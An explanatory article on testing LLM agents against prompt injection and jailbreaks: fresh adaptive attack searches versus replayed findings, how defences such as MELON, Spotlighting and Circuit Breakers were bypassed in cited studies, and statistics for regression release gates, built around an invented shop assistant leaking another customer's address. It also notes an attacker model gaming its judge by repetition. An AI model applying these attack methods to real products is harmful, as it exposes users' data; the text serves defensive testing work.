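| GPT-5.5 | not quoted | 20.8% |

These rates don't show whether the attacker was the same for every model, which affects how to interpret them. If the testers sent one stored set of attacks to both Opus models, the drop from 5.5% to 2.0% is a fair comparison on that set, but Opus 5 may have become resistant to those attacks in particular. If an attacker wrote new attacks for each model, the result is closer to what a real adversary would achieve, but the drop also reflects chance and any change in the attacker. A system card could resolve this by stating which attacker model and version was used against each target, whether the attacks were new, and how many times the testers repeated the whole run.

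### What else changes in a fresh run

A difference between two fresh runs can come from the target, the attacker, the budget or chance. Erdem's comparison of four attackers showed that replacing the attacker model can change the attack success rate by tens of percentage points. Even the same attacker achieves a partly different set of goals when run with a different seed.

The success rate also depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. MELON, one of the defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues, runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with a description of how it works. A tester who reads the developers' notes before the second run could therefore find more attacks even if the product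 has become slightly safer.

Human attackers are even harder to hold constant. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants, in which 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. The prizes rewarded short successful prompts, so people who had found an attack kept submitting shorter versions of it. The success rate depended partly on how many of them did so, and the filter probably didn't make the model weaker.

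A fresh search also tests the judge, because it keeps whatever scores well, including text that exploits a mistake in the scoring. In one of the experiments, the attacker model learned to repeat a string many times because this made the target more likely to echo it. The repetition raised the score without showing a real weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. A replay carries less of this risk because a recorded attack doesn't change in response to the scores.

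A fresh adaptive run also takes far more prompts than replaying earlier findings. The genetic search in the Alotaibi and Ahmed study scored 720 prompts per goal, or roughly 72,000 in one run over 100 goals. Replaying each of its 74 or so findings ten times would take about 740 messages. The exact ratio depends on the tool, but few teams can run several long searches after every change to a product.

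### When a run finds nothing

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent might face, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate would be 2.3% (1 − 0.05^(1/129)). That limit applies only to the attacker and budget tested. More scenarios without a successful attack would lower it, but they wouldn't measure what a better attacker could do.

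In the study by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search and the human participants in a competition attacked the same 29 scenarios, which gives a direct check on how much the search can miss. The search succeeded in 20 scenarios (69%). At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, including the nine where the search had found nothing after 800 queries. The participants had an advantage in numbers, since hundreds of people could try a scenario while the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, not far ahead of the search, and the other two had lower rates than the search.

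One confirmed attack therefore proves that the product can be attacked, however lucky the attacker was, but a failed search doesn't prove that it can't be. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, none of 300 attempts succeeded when all seven safeguards protected Llama-2. They report this as no successful attack found within the search budget, "not as a measured zero".

A high block rate can mislead in a similar way. On Llama-2, one safeguard that reads the model's internal activations blocked the final prompts for 48 of 100 goals. But the search had reached only one of those 48 goals without any safeguard, so nearly all the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

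### Making two fresh runs comparable

To compare two versions of a product, the tester should use the same judge for both and give the attacker the same goals, instructions and knowledge of the defences. The tester should limit the number of queries to the target rather than the hours, because a slow server would give the attacker fewer tries in the same time.

The result can depend on how many queries the attacker is allowed. In the AgentDojo tests, the search succeeded within 20 queries in more than half of the scenarios on undefended Llama 3.3 and in fewer than half on MetaSecAlign. By 800 queries, the success rates were 100% and 96%. MetaSecAlign slowed the attacks but prevented few of them, so a test that stopped at 20 queries would have overstated its protection. A tester can show both the delay and the prevention by recording the query on which each goal first succeeded and plotting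 the success rate against the number of queries.

Both runs also need the same stopping rule. If they stop at the first success, goals with no success should stay in the comparison as "more than 800 queries". Leaving them out makes a strong defence look weaker, because only the easier goals count towards the median query count. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, for example, the median was 73.5 queries among successful searches, but more than half of all searches failed.

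The starting prompts also need to match. Alotaibi and Ahmed started each search against a safeguard from the final prompts of the search against the bare model, so the attacks on the safeguards had more time to improve. As a result, the success rate on Llama-2 rose from 15% without a safeguard to 50% with the perturbation aggregator, which sends the model several slightly altered copies of a prompt and returns a reply from the majority. To find out why the safeguard seemed to help the attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the final prompts from each search to the model with and without the aggregator.

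| Search that produced the prompts | Success without the aggregator | Success with the aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Against the bare model | 15% | 17% |
| Against the model with the aggregator | 42% | 53% |

Most of the increase came from the prompts. The search against the aggregator had found stronger attacks, which also worked much better on the bare model. On the same prompts, the aggregator made a difference of only 2 or 11 points, and the 11-point difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Testers who still have access to both versions of a product can make the same check by sending the attacks from each fresh run to the other version.

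Pairing the results by goal makes small changes easier to detect. Some goals are easy in both versions and some are hard in both, so only the goals whose result changed carry information about the update. Suppose b goals succeed only before the update and c only after it. If the update did nothing, each of these goals was equally likely to fall on either side. McNemar's test measures how surprising the split is, and for large counts it is close to

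z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. On Vicuna, the aggregator lowered the success rate from 74% to 65% over 300 attempts (100 goals with three seeds). In 43 cases the attack succeeded only without the aggregator and in 15 only with it, so z = 28/√58, or about 3.7. Treating the two sets of 300 as unrelated would give only about 2.5. The result applies to these 100 goals and wouldn't necessarily hold for others.

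A tester who uses several seeds should pool the results into one test. Running a separate test for each of three seeds and reporting only the best result raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

The tester also needs to run the attacker more than once on the unchanged version, to measure how much the results vary from run to run. In an invented example, the shop runs the same attacker on 100 goals, with three seeds for each version of the assistant.

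| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 31 | 26 | 33 | 30 |
| New assistant | 20 | 25 | 18 | 21 |

From the second seed alone, the shop would have concluded that the update did nothing, and from the third alone, that it had nearly halved the number of successful attacks. The average drop is 9 goals, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 17. The update probably helped, but three seeds are too few to measure a modest improvement precisely, although they are enough to prevent the worst mistakes.

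Many published comparisons lack this check. Nasr and colleagues ran one search per scenario and warn that results vary a lot between runs. The 28-point drop they report for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini is too large to be luck over 80 scenarios. Another defence, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, lowered the rate from 75% to 69%, a difference of less than one standard error that could easily be noise.

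A fair comparison should also include ordinary tasks, since an agent that refuses everything is hard to attack. PIGuard lowered the search's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%.

### Benchmarks that testers rebuild on purpose

A compromise is to generate new attacks occasionally and keep them fixed between updates. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary et al., 2025) argues that searching for attacks separately against each model makes for a poor comparison, because each model then faces different prompts, often found with different amounts of compute. The paper instead runs the search in advance on a few other models.

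They began with 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and generated a large pool of prompts by running existing attack methods, including TAP, against four small open models. They kept the 500 prompts that worked against the most of these models, then gave the same 500 to every model under test.

On models not used to build the benchmark, the selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the pool and 18.4% for HarmBench's plain requests. Very strong prompts can make models harder to compare, because scores bunch together when nearly every prompt works on nearly every model. Choosing the best prompts for each goal in turn lowered the average to 73.3% but separated more of the models.

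Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the benchmark without any of the original 500 prompts and compared how the two editions ranked ten models. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.822, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. At that value, only four of the 45 possible pairs of models were in a different order. A fresh set of attacks can therefore produce nearly the same ranking, at least when the goals, attack methods and development models stay the same. Success rates may still shift between editions, so, as with a replacement attacker, a team should run both editions on the same version of its product before switching.

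This method doesn't adapt its attacks to the model under test. One of the models, Llama3-8B-RR, was trained with a method called Circuit Breakers, and only 7% of the benchmark's prompts worked on it. When Nasr and colleagues let an attacker model learn from its failures against Circuit Breakers, the attacker succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench goals they tried. The two studies may have used different versions of the model and different judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 93 points. Zhang and colleagues say that their benchmark doesn't replace red teaming.

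A single team can follow a similar schedule with its own product. Promptfoo describes a typical routine of running the saved tests every day and generating new ones weekly or monthly. In the shop, each monthly search would start with the current assistant and its latest filters. The tester would then add to the daily set any attacks that replay well.

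## Whether an adaptively found attack can be a regression test

A regression test is a test that a team keeps after fixing a fault and reruns on every change to check whether the fault has returned. Monday's attack becomes a regression test if the shop adds it to its daily set, and the test fails whenever the attack succeeds. This is common advice. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes two stages. In the exploration stage, people or programs search for attacks, and the team turns some of the successful ones into reproducible test cases. In the consolidation stage, the team adds those cases to its regular test suites. *REPRO* (2026), which presents an automated attacker, proposes storing its successful attacks and replaying them against later versions of the product.

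There is a serious argument that this can't work for attacks found by adaptive search. It has four premises:

1. A regression test needs a fixed input.
2. It needs a fixed verdict, so that an unchanged product always passes or always fails.
3. A failure must point to a change in the product.
4. A pass must mean that the fault is still fixed.

An adaptive attacker writes new messages on every run, the target's replies vary, and the tool records only one of many possible wordings of the attack. By this argument, an adaptively found attack meets none of the four requirements.

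### A fixed input and a fixed verdict

Rerunning the attack loop changes the input, but the tester can instead store the messages and replay them, inserting the recorded conversation where the attack needs it. The replay still runs against the developers' current system prompt and tools, so it can serve as a regression test for changes to them.

A fixed verdict is harder to get because the assistant doesn't always give the same reply, even though a program that searches for the planted address always gives the same verdict on the same reply. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) compare this inconsistency to that of a flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged software. They argue that tests of AI agents need assertions about a series of runs instead of a single run.

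*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives such a rule for agents that do ordinary tasks. The tester runs a task many times, computes the Wilson interval for the success rate, and compares it with a required rate. The agent passes if the whole interval lies above the required rate and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With a required rate of 85%, 45 successful runs out of 50 are inconclusive, because the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. A 90% success rate over 200 runs is just enough to pass.

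Under this rule, the shop would need 73 replays without a single success to show that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time. It needs far fewer if it only has to tell two distant rates apart, such as 2% while the repair holds and 40% if the fault returns. The result of the repeated test will then seldom change unless the product does.

### A failure that points to a change

A run of successful replays probably means the attack's success rate has risen, but the cause may lie outside the team's code. The company that hosts the model may have changed a filter, or someone may have edited the judge's instructions. Huo and colleagues note that a developer may be unable to tell whether a failed agent test reflects a real defect, a chance reply or a problem in the environment.

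Repeating the attack accounts for chance variation in the replies, and restoring the planted data and pinning the judge control much of the environment. To separate the remaining causes, the tester can replay the attack on the previous version in the same hour. If both versions now leak the address, the team's latest change did not cause the leak, but customers are still exposed. The third premise is therefore too narrow if "the product" means only the team's code. A failure should indicate a change in the system that customers use, whoever made it.

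Bhardwaj also proposes a more sensitive way to detect changes. It records each run as a list of numbers, such as how often the agent called each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was, and uses a statistical test to compare the lists from the old and new versions. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this method had 86% power to detect changes where pass/fail counts had none, though that result comes from the tool's own developer. The method also detects any change in behaviour, harmful or not. In the shop, a sudden rise in lookup calls would give a developer something useful to investigate, but it would be a poor reason to hold a release.

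### A pass that means the fault is fixed

Recording and repeating the attack can't establish the last premise. If the developers only block the wording of the fifth message, the recorded attack will fail on every replay, but the lookup tool will still return any order to anyone. Making the test more repeatable would then only make the wrong conclusion, that the vulnerability is fixed, look better supported.

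Ordinary regression tests have the same gap in principle. A programmer could make a failing test pass by adding a special case for its exact input, though a code reviewer would normally object. In AI products, such special cases are a normal kind of repair. Developers add instructions, filters or training examples, and nobody can tell from reading a new instruction how many wordings it covers. The coverage can be narrow, as it was for the defences that stopped old templates but not new searches.

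How much a pass means therefore depends on the repair. If the developers make the lookup tool check who is asking, no wording can get another customer's order through that tool. The shop can then test the check directly with a short program that calls the tool as the first customer, requests the second customer's order, and passes only if the tool returns an error. This test meets all four requirements for that fault without using attack text or a language model. If the repair is instead a filter meant to recognise hostile requests, no equivalent test exists because nobody can list every hostile request, and a pass means only that the recorded attack is still blocked.

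That narrower result is still useful, because later edits sometimes undo repairs. Braintrust's *LLM red teaming* (2026), a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, gives the example of an instruction added to a prompt to stop a particular attack. If the reason for the instruction appears only in an old report, a colleague who later tidies the prompt may delete the instruction.

### Lessons from flaky tests

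Software engineers have long had to work with unreliable tests. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google were flaky and that almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. Of the changes from passing to failing, 84% involved a flaky test. An average project had about 1,000 tests, so about 15 were likely to fail before any release.

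Developers who keep getting such signals stop trusting them. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) reports that they then disregard the test results and merge code that contains real failures. Developers would probably also come to ignore a suite of attacks that raised several false alarms on every run.

Not all of Google's remedies suit attacks. One lets developers mark a test as flaky, so that it reports a failure only after failing three times in a row. For ordinary software the main drawback is delay, since a test of broken code usually fails every time. But an attack that works 40% of the time succeeds three times in a row only 6.4% of the time (0.4³), so the same rule would miss such a regression about 94% of the time.

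Another remedy is quarantine, which takes a very flaky test out of the release decision and files a bug report. Micco warns that this can mask a real fault. Another post on the Google Testing Blog explains that the danger is greatest when the randomness is in the product itself, because ignoring the test then means ignoring a fault in the product. With attacks, the randomness usually is in the product, so a test is working correctly if it fails one time in ten because the assistant leaks an address one time in ten.

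Micco describes a third tool, which detects changes in how flaky a test is and tries to identify the code change responsible. This tool is the best template for attack testing. A finding's replay rate is its flakiness level, and a rise in that rate is a regression.

### Lessons from fuzzers

Fuzzers also find crashes by random search, yet programmers routinely use those crashes as regression tests. LLVM's documentation for libFuzzer says that a saved collection of inputs can also serve as a regression check. ClusterFuzz, Google's system for running fuzzers, retests each saved crash daily against the latest build until the crash no longer occurs. According to Google's *Fixing a bug*, ClusterFuzz then marks the bug as fixed and links to the range of changes that contains the fix. A random search can therefore produce a stable test if replaying the input it found gives the same result each time.

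Attacks often lack that stability. Suppose a tool applied ClusterFuzz's routine, with one replay a day, to an attack that works 40% of the time. Even if nobody had repaired anything, the tool would mark the fault as fixed on the first day 60% of the time, and within three days 94% of the time.

Fuzzing systems also minimise test cases, which Google's ClusterFuzz glossary defines as reducing a test case to the smallest size that still triggers the same underlying bug. An attack tester can do something similar by deleting one sentence at a time, but has to replay each shortened version several times. Suppose the fifth message has eight sentences, of which four are necessary. The attack works 80% of the time with all four and 10% of the time if one is missing. If the tester tries each deletion once and keeps the deletion whenever the attack still works, there is a 34% chance of losing at least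 one necessary sentence (1 − 0.9⁴). Requiring five successes in ten replays cuts this to less than 1%, but takes about 80 messages.

Randomness also makes it harder to find the change that brought a fault back. A search that repeatedly halves a list of 32 versions needs five tests. If each test is right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time, so the tester should replay the attack more times per test than in a routine check. The shop can keep its own old versions to search through, but it can't restore a hosted model to last month's state.

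ClusterFuzz generally treats crashes that don't reproduce reliably as unimportant, except for some that occur very often. Chromium's *Reproducing ClusterFuzz bugs* tells developers not to spend long rerunning an unreliable crash, and lets them close the report if it contains too little information to work with. This makes sense for a crash that nobody can trace, but a rare leak from the shop's assistant is different because the transcript shows which lookup returned the wrong order, and an attacker can try again.

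### Lessons from property-based testing

In property-based testing, a developer states a property that must hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs that might violate it. For the shop, the property would be that no customer receives another customer's order. The property stays the same while the inputs vary, which weakens the premise that a regression test needs a fixed input.

Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool for Python, starts each run by retrying inputs that failed before, then generates new ones. According to Hypothesis' *Replaying failed tests*, the tool automatically saves failures in a local database, but an upgrade or an edit to the test can invalidate them. If an input must run every time, the developer should write it into the test's source code with the `@example` marker. *Reproducing failures* calls an input saved this way a regression test, while the documentation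 page on the database compares the database to a cache.

An attack suite needs the same separation. Findings that can block a release belong in a file beside the product's code, where reviewers can see every edit. The histories that Promptfoo and *REPRO* keep are better used as starting points for new searches.

The comparison doesn't hold when a failure doesn't repeat. Hypothesis allows randomness inside a test as long as it doesn't affect whether the test passes. Hypothesis' *Flaky failures* explains that the tool raises an error if an input fails once and then passes on replay, because saving, shrinking and searching for failing inputs all depend on a stable outcome. Most attacks would trigger that error. A tester can largely avoid the problem by testing a count, such as "no more than one successful attack in ten replays".

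*The pain of randomized testing* (2015), written by a developer of Hypothesis, accepts that a random search may miss a bug but calls random failures of correct code "terrible". A fresh attack search can cause a subtler problem even when it finds a real leak, because the leak may have existed for months and the search may have found it today by luck. The shop should repair the leak, but blocking an unrelated change to the returns page would not protect anyone, since the leak is already in the live product.

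### A release gate with invented numbers

Suppose the shop replays each finding ten times before a release and holds the release if two or more replays succeed. While the repair holds, the attack still works 2% of the time, perhaps because the assistant occasionally ignores a new instruction. If the repair is lost, the attack works 40% of the time. Let X be the number of successes in ten independent replays. The chance of a false alarm is

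P(X ≥ 2) = 1 − 0.98^10 − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98^9 ≈ 1.6%

and the chance of missing a regression is

P(X ≤ 1) = 0.6^10 + 10 × 0.4 × 0.6^9 ≈ 4.6%

Both are acceptable for one finding. But a suite of 200 such findings raises about 3 false alarms per run, and only 4% of runs raise none, so the shop would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

One remedy that takes little extra testing is to replay each failing finding another ten times and hold the release only if the second batch fails too. The false-alarm rate for each finding falls to 1.6% of 1.6%, so the whole suite raises about one false alarm every 20 runs. The detection rate falls from 95% to about 91%, because a real regression now has to fail both batches. The table compares this rule with alternatives.

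| Rule for each of 200 findings | False alarms per run | Regressions caught | Replays if every repair holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 replay, fail on a success | 4 | 40% | 200 |
| 10 replays, fail on 1 or more | 37 | 99% | 2,000 |
| 10 replays, fail on 2 or more | 3 | 95% | 2,000 |
| 10 replays, fail on 3 or more | 0.2 | 83% | 2,000 |
| 10 replays, fail on 4 or more | less than 0.01 | 62% | 2,000 |
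| Fail on 2 or more of 10, twice in a row | 0.05 | 91% | about 2,030 |

The second batch works better than a higher threshold on a single batch, and it adds few replays because only about three findings need it. For large suites, Bhardwaj recommends the standard Holm-Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows. With 200 findings and a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the first alarm would need a result whose probability under the fixed rate is at most 0.025%. In ten replays that means at least four successes, so the gate would catch only 62% of regressions.

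*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the stricter policy of requiring every new deployment to pass the full suite of converted attacks. With one replay per finding, the shop's suite would pass only 1.8% of the time even if every repair held, yet it would miss 60% of individual regressions. The strict policy does suit faults that the developers have fixed in code. If the lookup tool can no longer return another customer's order, the attack's success rate after the repair is zero, so a single confirmed success is enough to hold the release.

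### When the calculation fails

All these figures assume independent replays. In practice, a temporary change to a hosted model can affect a whole day's tests. Suppose that on one day in 20, the rate for every fixed finding rises from 2% to 20%. On that day, both batches fail for 39% of the findings, so the shop gets about 78 confirmed alarms. Waiting until the next day to run the second batch would help identify a temporary change, though the shop would still need to know that its customers were more exposed to these attacks that day.

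The assumed rates matter as much as the assumption of independence. After 50 replays without a success, a true rate of 6% is still plausible, and at that rate the suite raises about 24 alarms in the first batch and 3 after the second. The suite can also miss a partial regression. If the rate rises only to 10%, the first batch catches it 26% of the time and the two-batch rule 7%. A finding that worked only 5% of the time before the repair doesn't belong in this gate. For such a finding, the shop needs a direct test of the fault or many more replays.

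The replay method also affects detection. The inserted conversation worked 80% of the time before the repair, and ten replays at that rate almost always include at least two successes. The five-message script worked 24% of the time, so a batch of ten would include at least two successes only 73% of the time. The shop might use the inserted conversation as its gate and run the script less often to check the whole route.

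Detecting a smaller change takes many more runs. Bhardwaj estimates about 100 runs per task to detect a 10-point drop in an agent's pass rate, although the printed formula gives 190 when the agent normally passes 90% of the time. The shop needs only ten replays because its two rates are 38 points apart.

A sequential test can save some replays by checking the results after each one and stopping early. With roughly the same error limits as the ten-replay gate, it would pass a finding after seven blocked replays in a row, which happens 87% of the time if the repair holds. It would take about eight replays on average. Bhardwaj reports a 78% saving with this method, but the shop's test is too short to save that much.

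The cost of replaying attacks depends on the product. Bhardwaj puts a complex run of an advanced agent at $5 to $15, so the shop's 2,000 replays would cost $10,000 to $30,000. But the 7,605 runs in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227, or about 3 cents each. At that price, the replays would cost about $60. A short support conversation probably costs closer to 3 cents than to $5.

Some guides avoid these calculations by setting a limit on the average. An example from Promptfoo blocks deployment when the overall attack success rate exceeds 15%. In a suite of 200 attacks with one try each, 30 could succeed without blocking deployment. Such a limit can detect a general weakening of the product, but it can't be relied on to detect the failure of a single repair. If the success rate of one repaired attack rises from 2% to 40%, the average rises by less than 0.2 percentage points.

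Langfuse's *LLM regression testing*, another software company's guide, also uses averages, and recommends setting the passing score below the normal score to allow for random variation. It suggests that a failed exact check should block a change, while low scores from a judge model should only produce warnings until the scores prove stable. This suits the shop, where a program can check for the leaked address.

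*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) offers a more careful sequential test of whether replacing a whole model has made overall performance worse. The test detected 651 of 660 deliberately introduced regressions of at least 2 percentage points within 5,000 test cases. None of the 2,406 comparisons without a real decline caused an alarm, which puts the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate at about 0.12%. On language models, the test detected about 92% of the regressions, but these models were small, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It could complement the shop's gate, but like any test of an overall rate, it could miss the return of one fault.

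### The life of a finding

The shop's finding starts as one logged success. The tester first replays it 20 times in fresh conversations with the same planted data. If 16 replays succeed, the finding is a good candidate for the gate. If none succeed, it stays out of the gate, but a developer should still read the transcript for signs of a fault.

Next, the tester removes whatever the attack doesn't need. Here, the attack still works with only the assistant's earlier offer and four of the eight sentences in the fifth message. A shorter attack is easier to understand and less likely to stop working because of an irrelevant change. The tester also keeps the original, since the shorter version may trigger the fault in a slightly different way.

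The tester then adds, say, five paraphrases. If the developers block only the original wording, some of the paraphrases will probably still work. Withholding a few from the developers makes it harder to write a repair that fits only the test. To save money, the tester could replay each paraphrase twice instead of replaying one message ten times. This works well if a lost repair affects all five, but if only one returns to a 40% success rate, the two-success rule catches it just 24% of the time.

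Every attack also needs a matching harmless request. In the shop, the first customer asks for the delivery address of their own order in words similar to the attack's, and the assistant should answer. Without this test, an assistant that refused every question about deliveries would get a perfect score. Braintrust recommends keeping attacks and ordinary requests in separate sets, because a refusal can be correct in one and a failure in the other. The shop can apply the same gate to the harmless request and investigate if the assistant refuses it two or more times in ten.

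The test should check for the effect of the attack, such as the leaked address or the wrong lookup, not the wording of the reply. In *AgentRedBench*, every scenario in the final set gives the judge a specific string, web address or destination to look for, so the judge doesn't have to assess the "spirit" of the attack. The shop should change the planted address regularly, because otherwise a filter that blocks "14 Elm Road" could make the test pass. Huo and colleagues note that developers who inspect an agent's tool calls while debugging rarely turn those checks into automated tests.

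After that, the developers repair the lookup tool and write the direct test of its access check. The tester replays the attack, its paraphrases and the harmless twin on both the old and new versions. If the attack still works on the old version but fails on the new one, something in the new version stopped it, and the tool calls should show that it was the access check.

A regression test that has passed for a year may no longer be able to detect the fault it was meant to catch. Mutation testing, which Bhardwaj adapts to agents, checks for this by introducing faults on purpose and counting how many the tests catch. The shop can switch off the access check in a private copy of the assistant and replay the attack there. If the attack works 40% of the time, the test can still detect the fault, and the shop can use 40% as the regressed rate in its gate. If the attack never works, the recording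 is out of date, and the tester can run the attacker against the private copy to find a replacement.

A tester should keep a finding in the regression suite even after a long series of passes, because an old weakness can return in a new model. The tester can retire it if, for example, the developer removes the feature it attacked or another finding exposes the same fault more reliably. The tester should then record the reason and keep the transcript, in case the feature comes back.

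### A combined schedule

Promptfoo's routine of daily replays and weekly or monthly new tests is a sensible start for a product that depends on a hosted model, since the model can change even when the shop changes nothing. But this schedule can leave a new repair untested against fresh attacks for weeks, so the shop could also run tests after particular events.

| When | What the shop runs | What happens after a failure |
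|---|---|---|
| Every change to the prompt, model, tools or data access | Direct tests of repaired code, the replay gate and the harmless twins | The shop holds the change |
| Every day | The same tests on the live service | Someone investigates, starting with changes at the model's provider |
| After every repair | A short fresh search for the repaired fault | The developers reopen the repair |
| Every week or month | A fresh search over all goals with the pinned attacker | The tester confirms each new finding by replay |
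| Before a major release | A fresh search with a current attacker, and human testers if possible | The release manager decides according to the harm |

The search after a repair can be short because it has only one goal. *REPRO* reports a median of 24 queries to the target per goal, and recommends a focused search after each model update or change to a prompt template. A harder target would need more queries. A search that finds nothing does not prove that the repair works.

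The interval between full searches should depend on how long the shop can tolerate an undiscovered weakness. Suppose a new weakness appears at a random time and each search has a 50% chance of finding it. On average, the first search comes half an interval later and the shop needs two searches to find the weakness, so the expected delay is one and a half intervals. That is about 10 days with weekly searches and 45 days with monthly ones. If the monthly search used a larger budget and always found the weakness, the delay would still be about 15 days, so the shop would do better with the weaker search every week.
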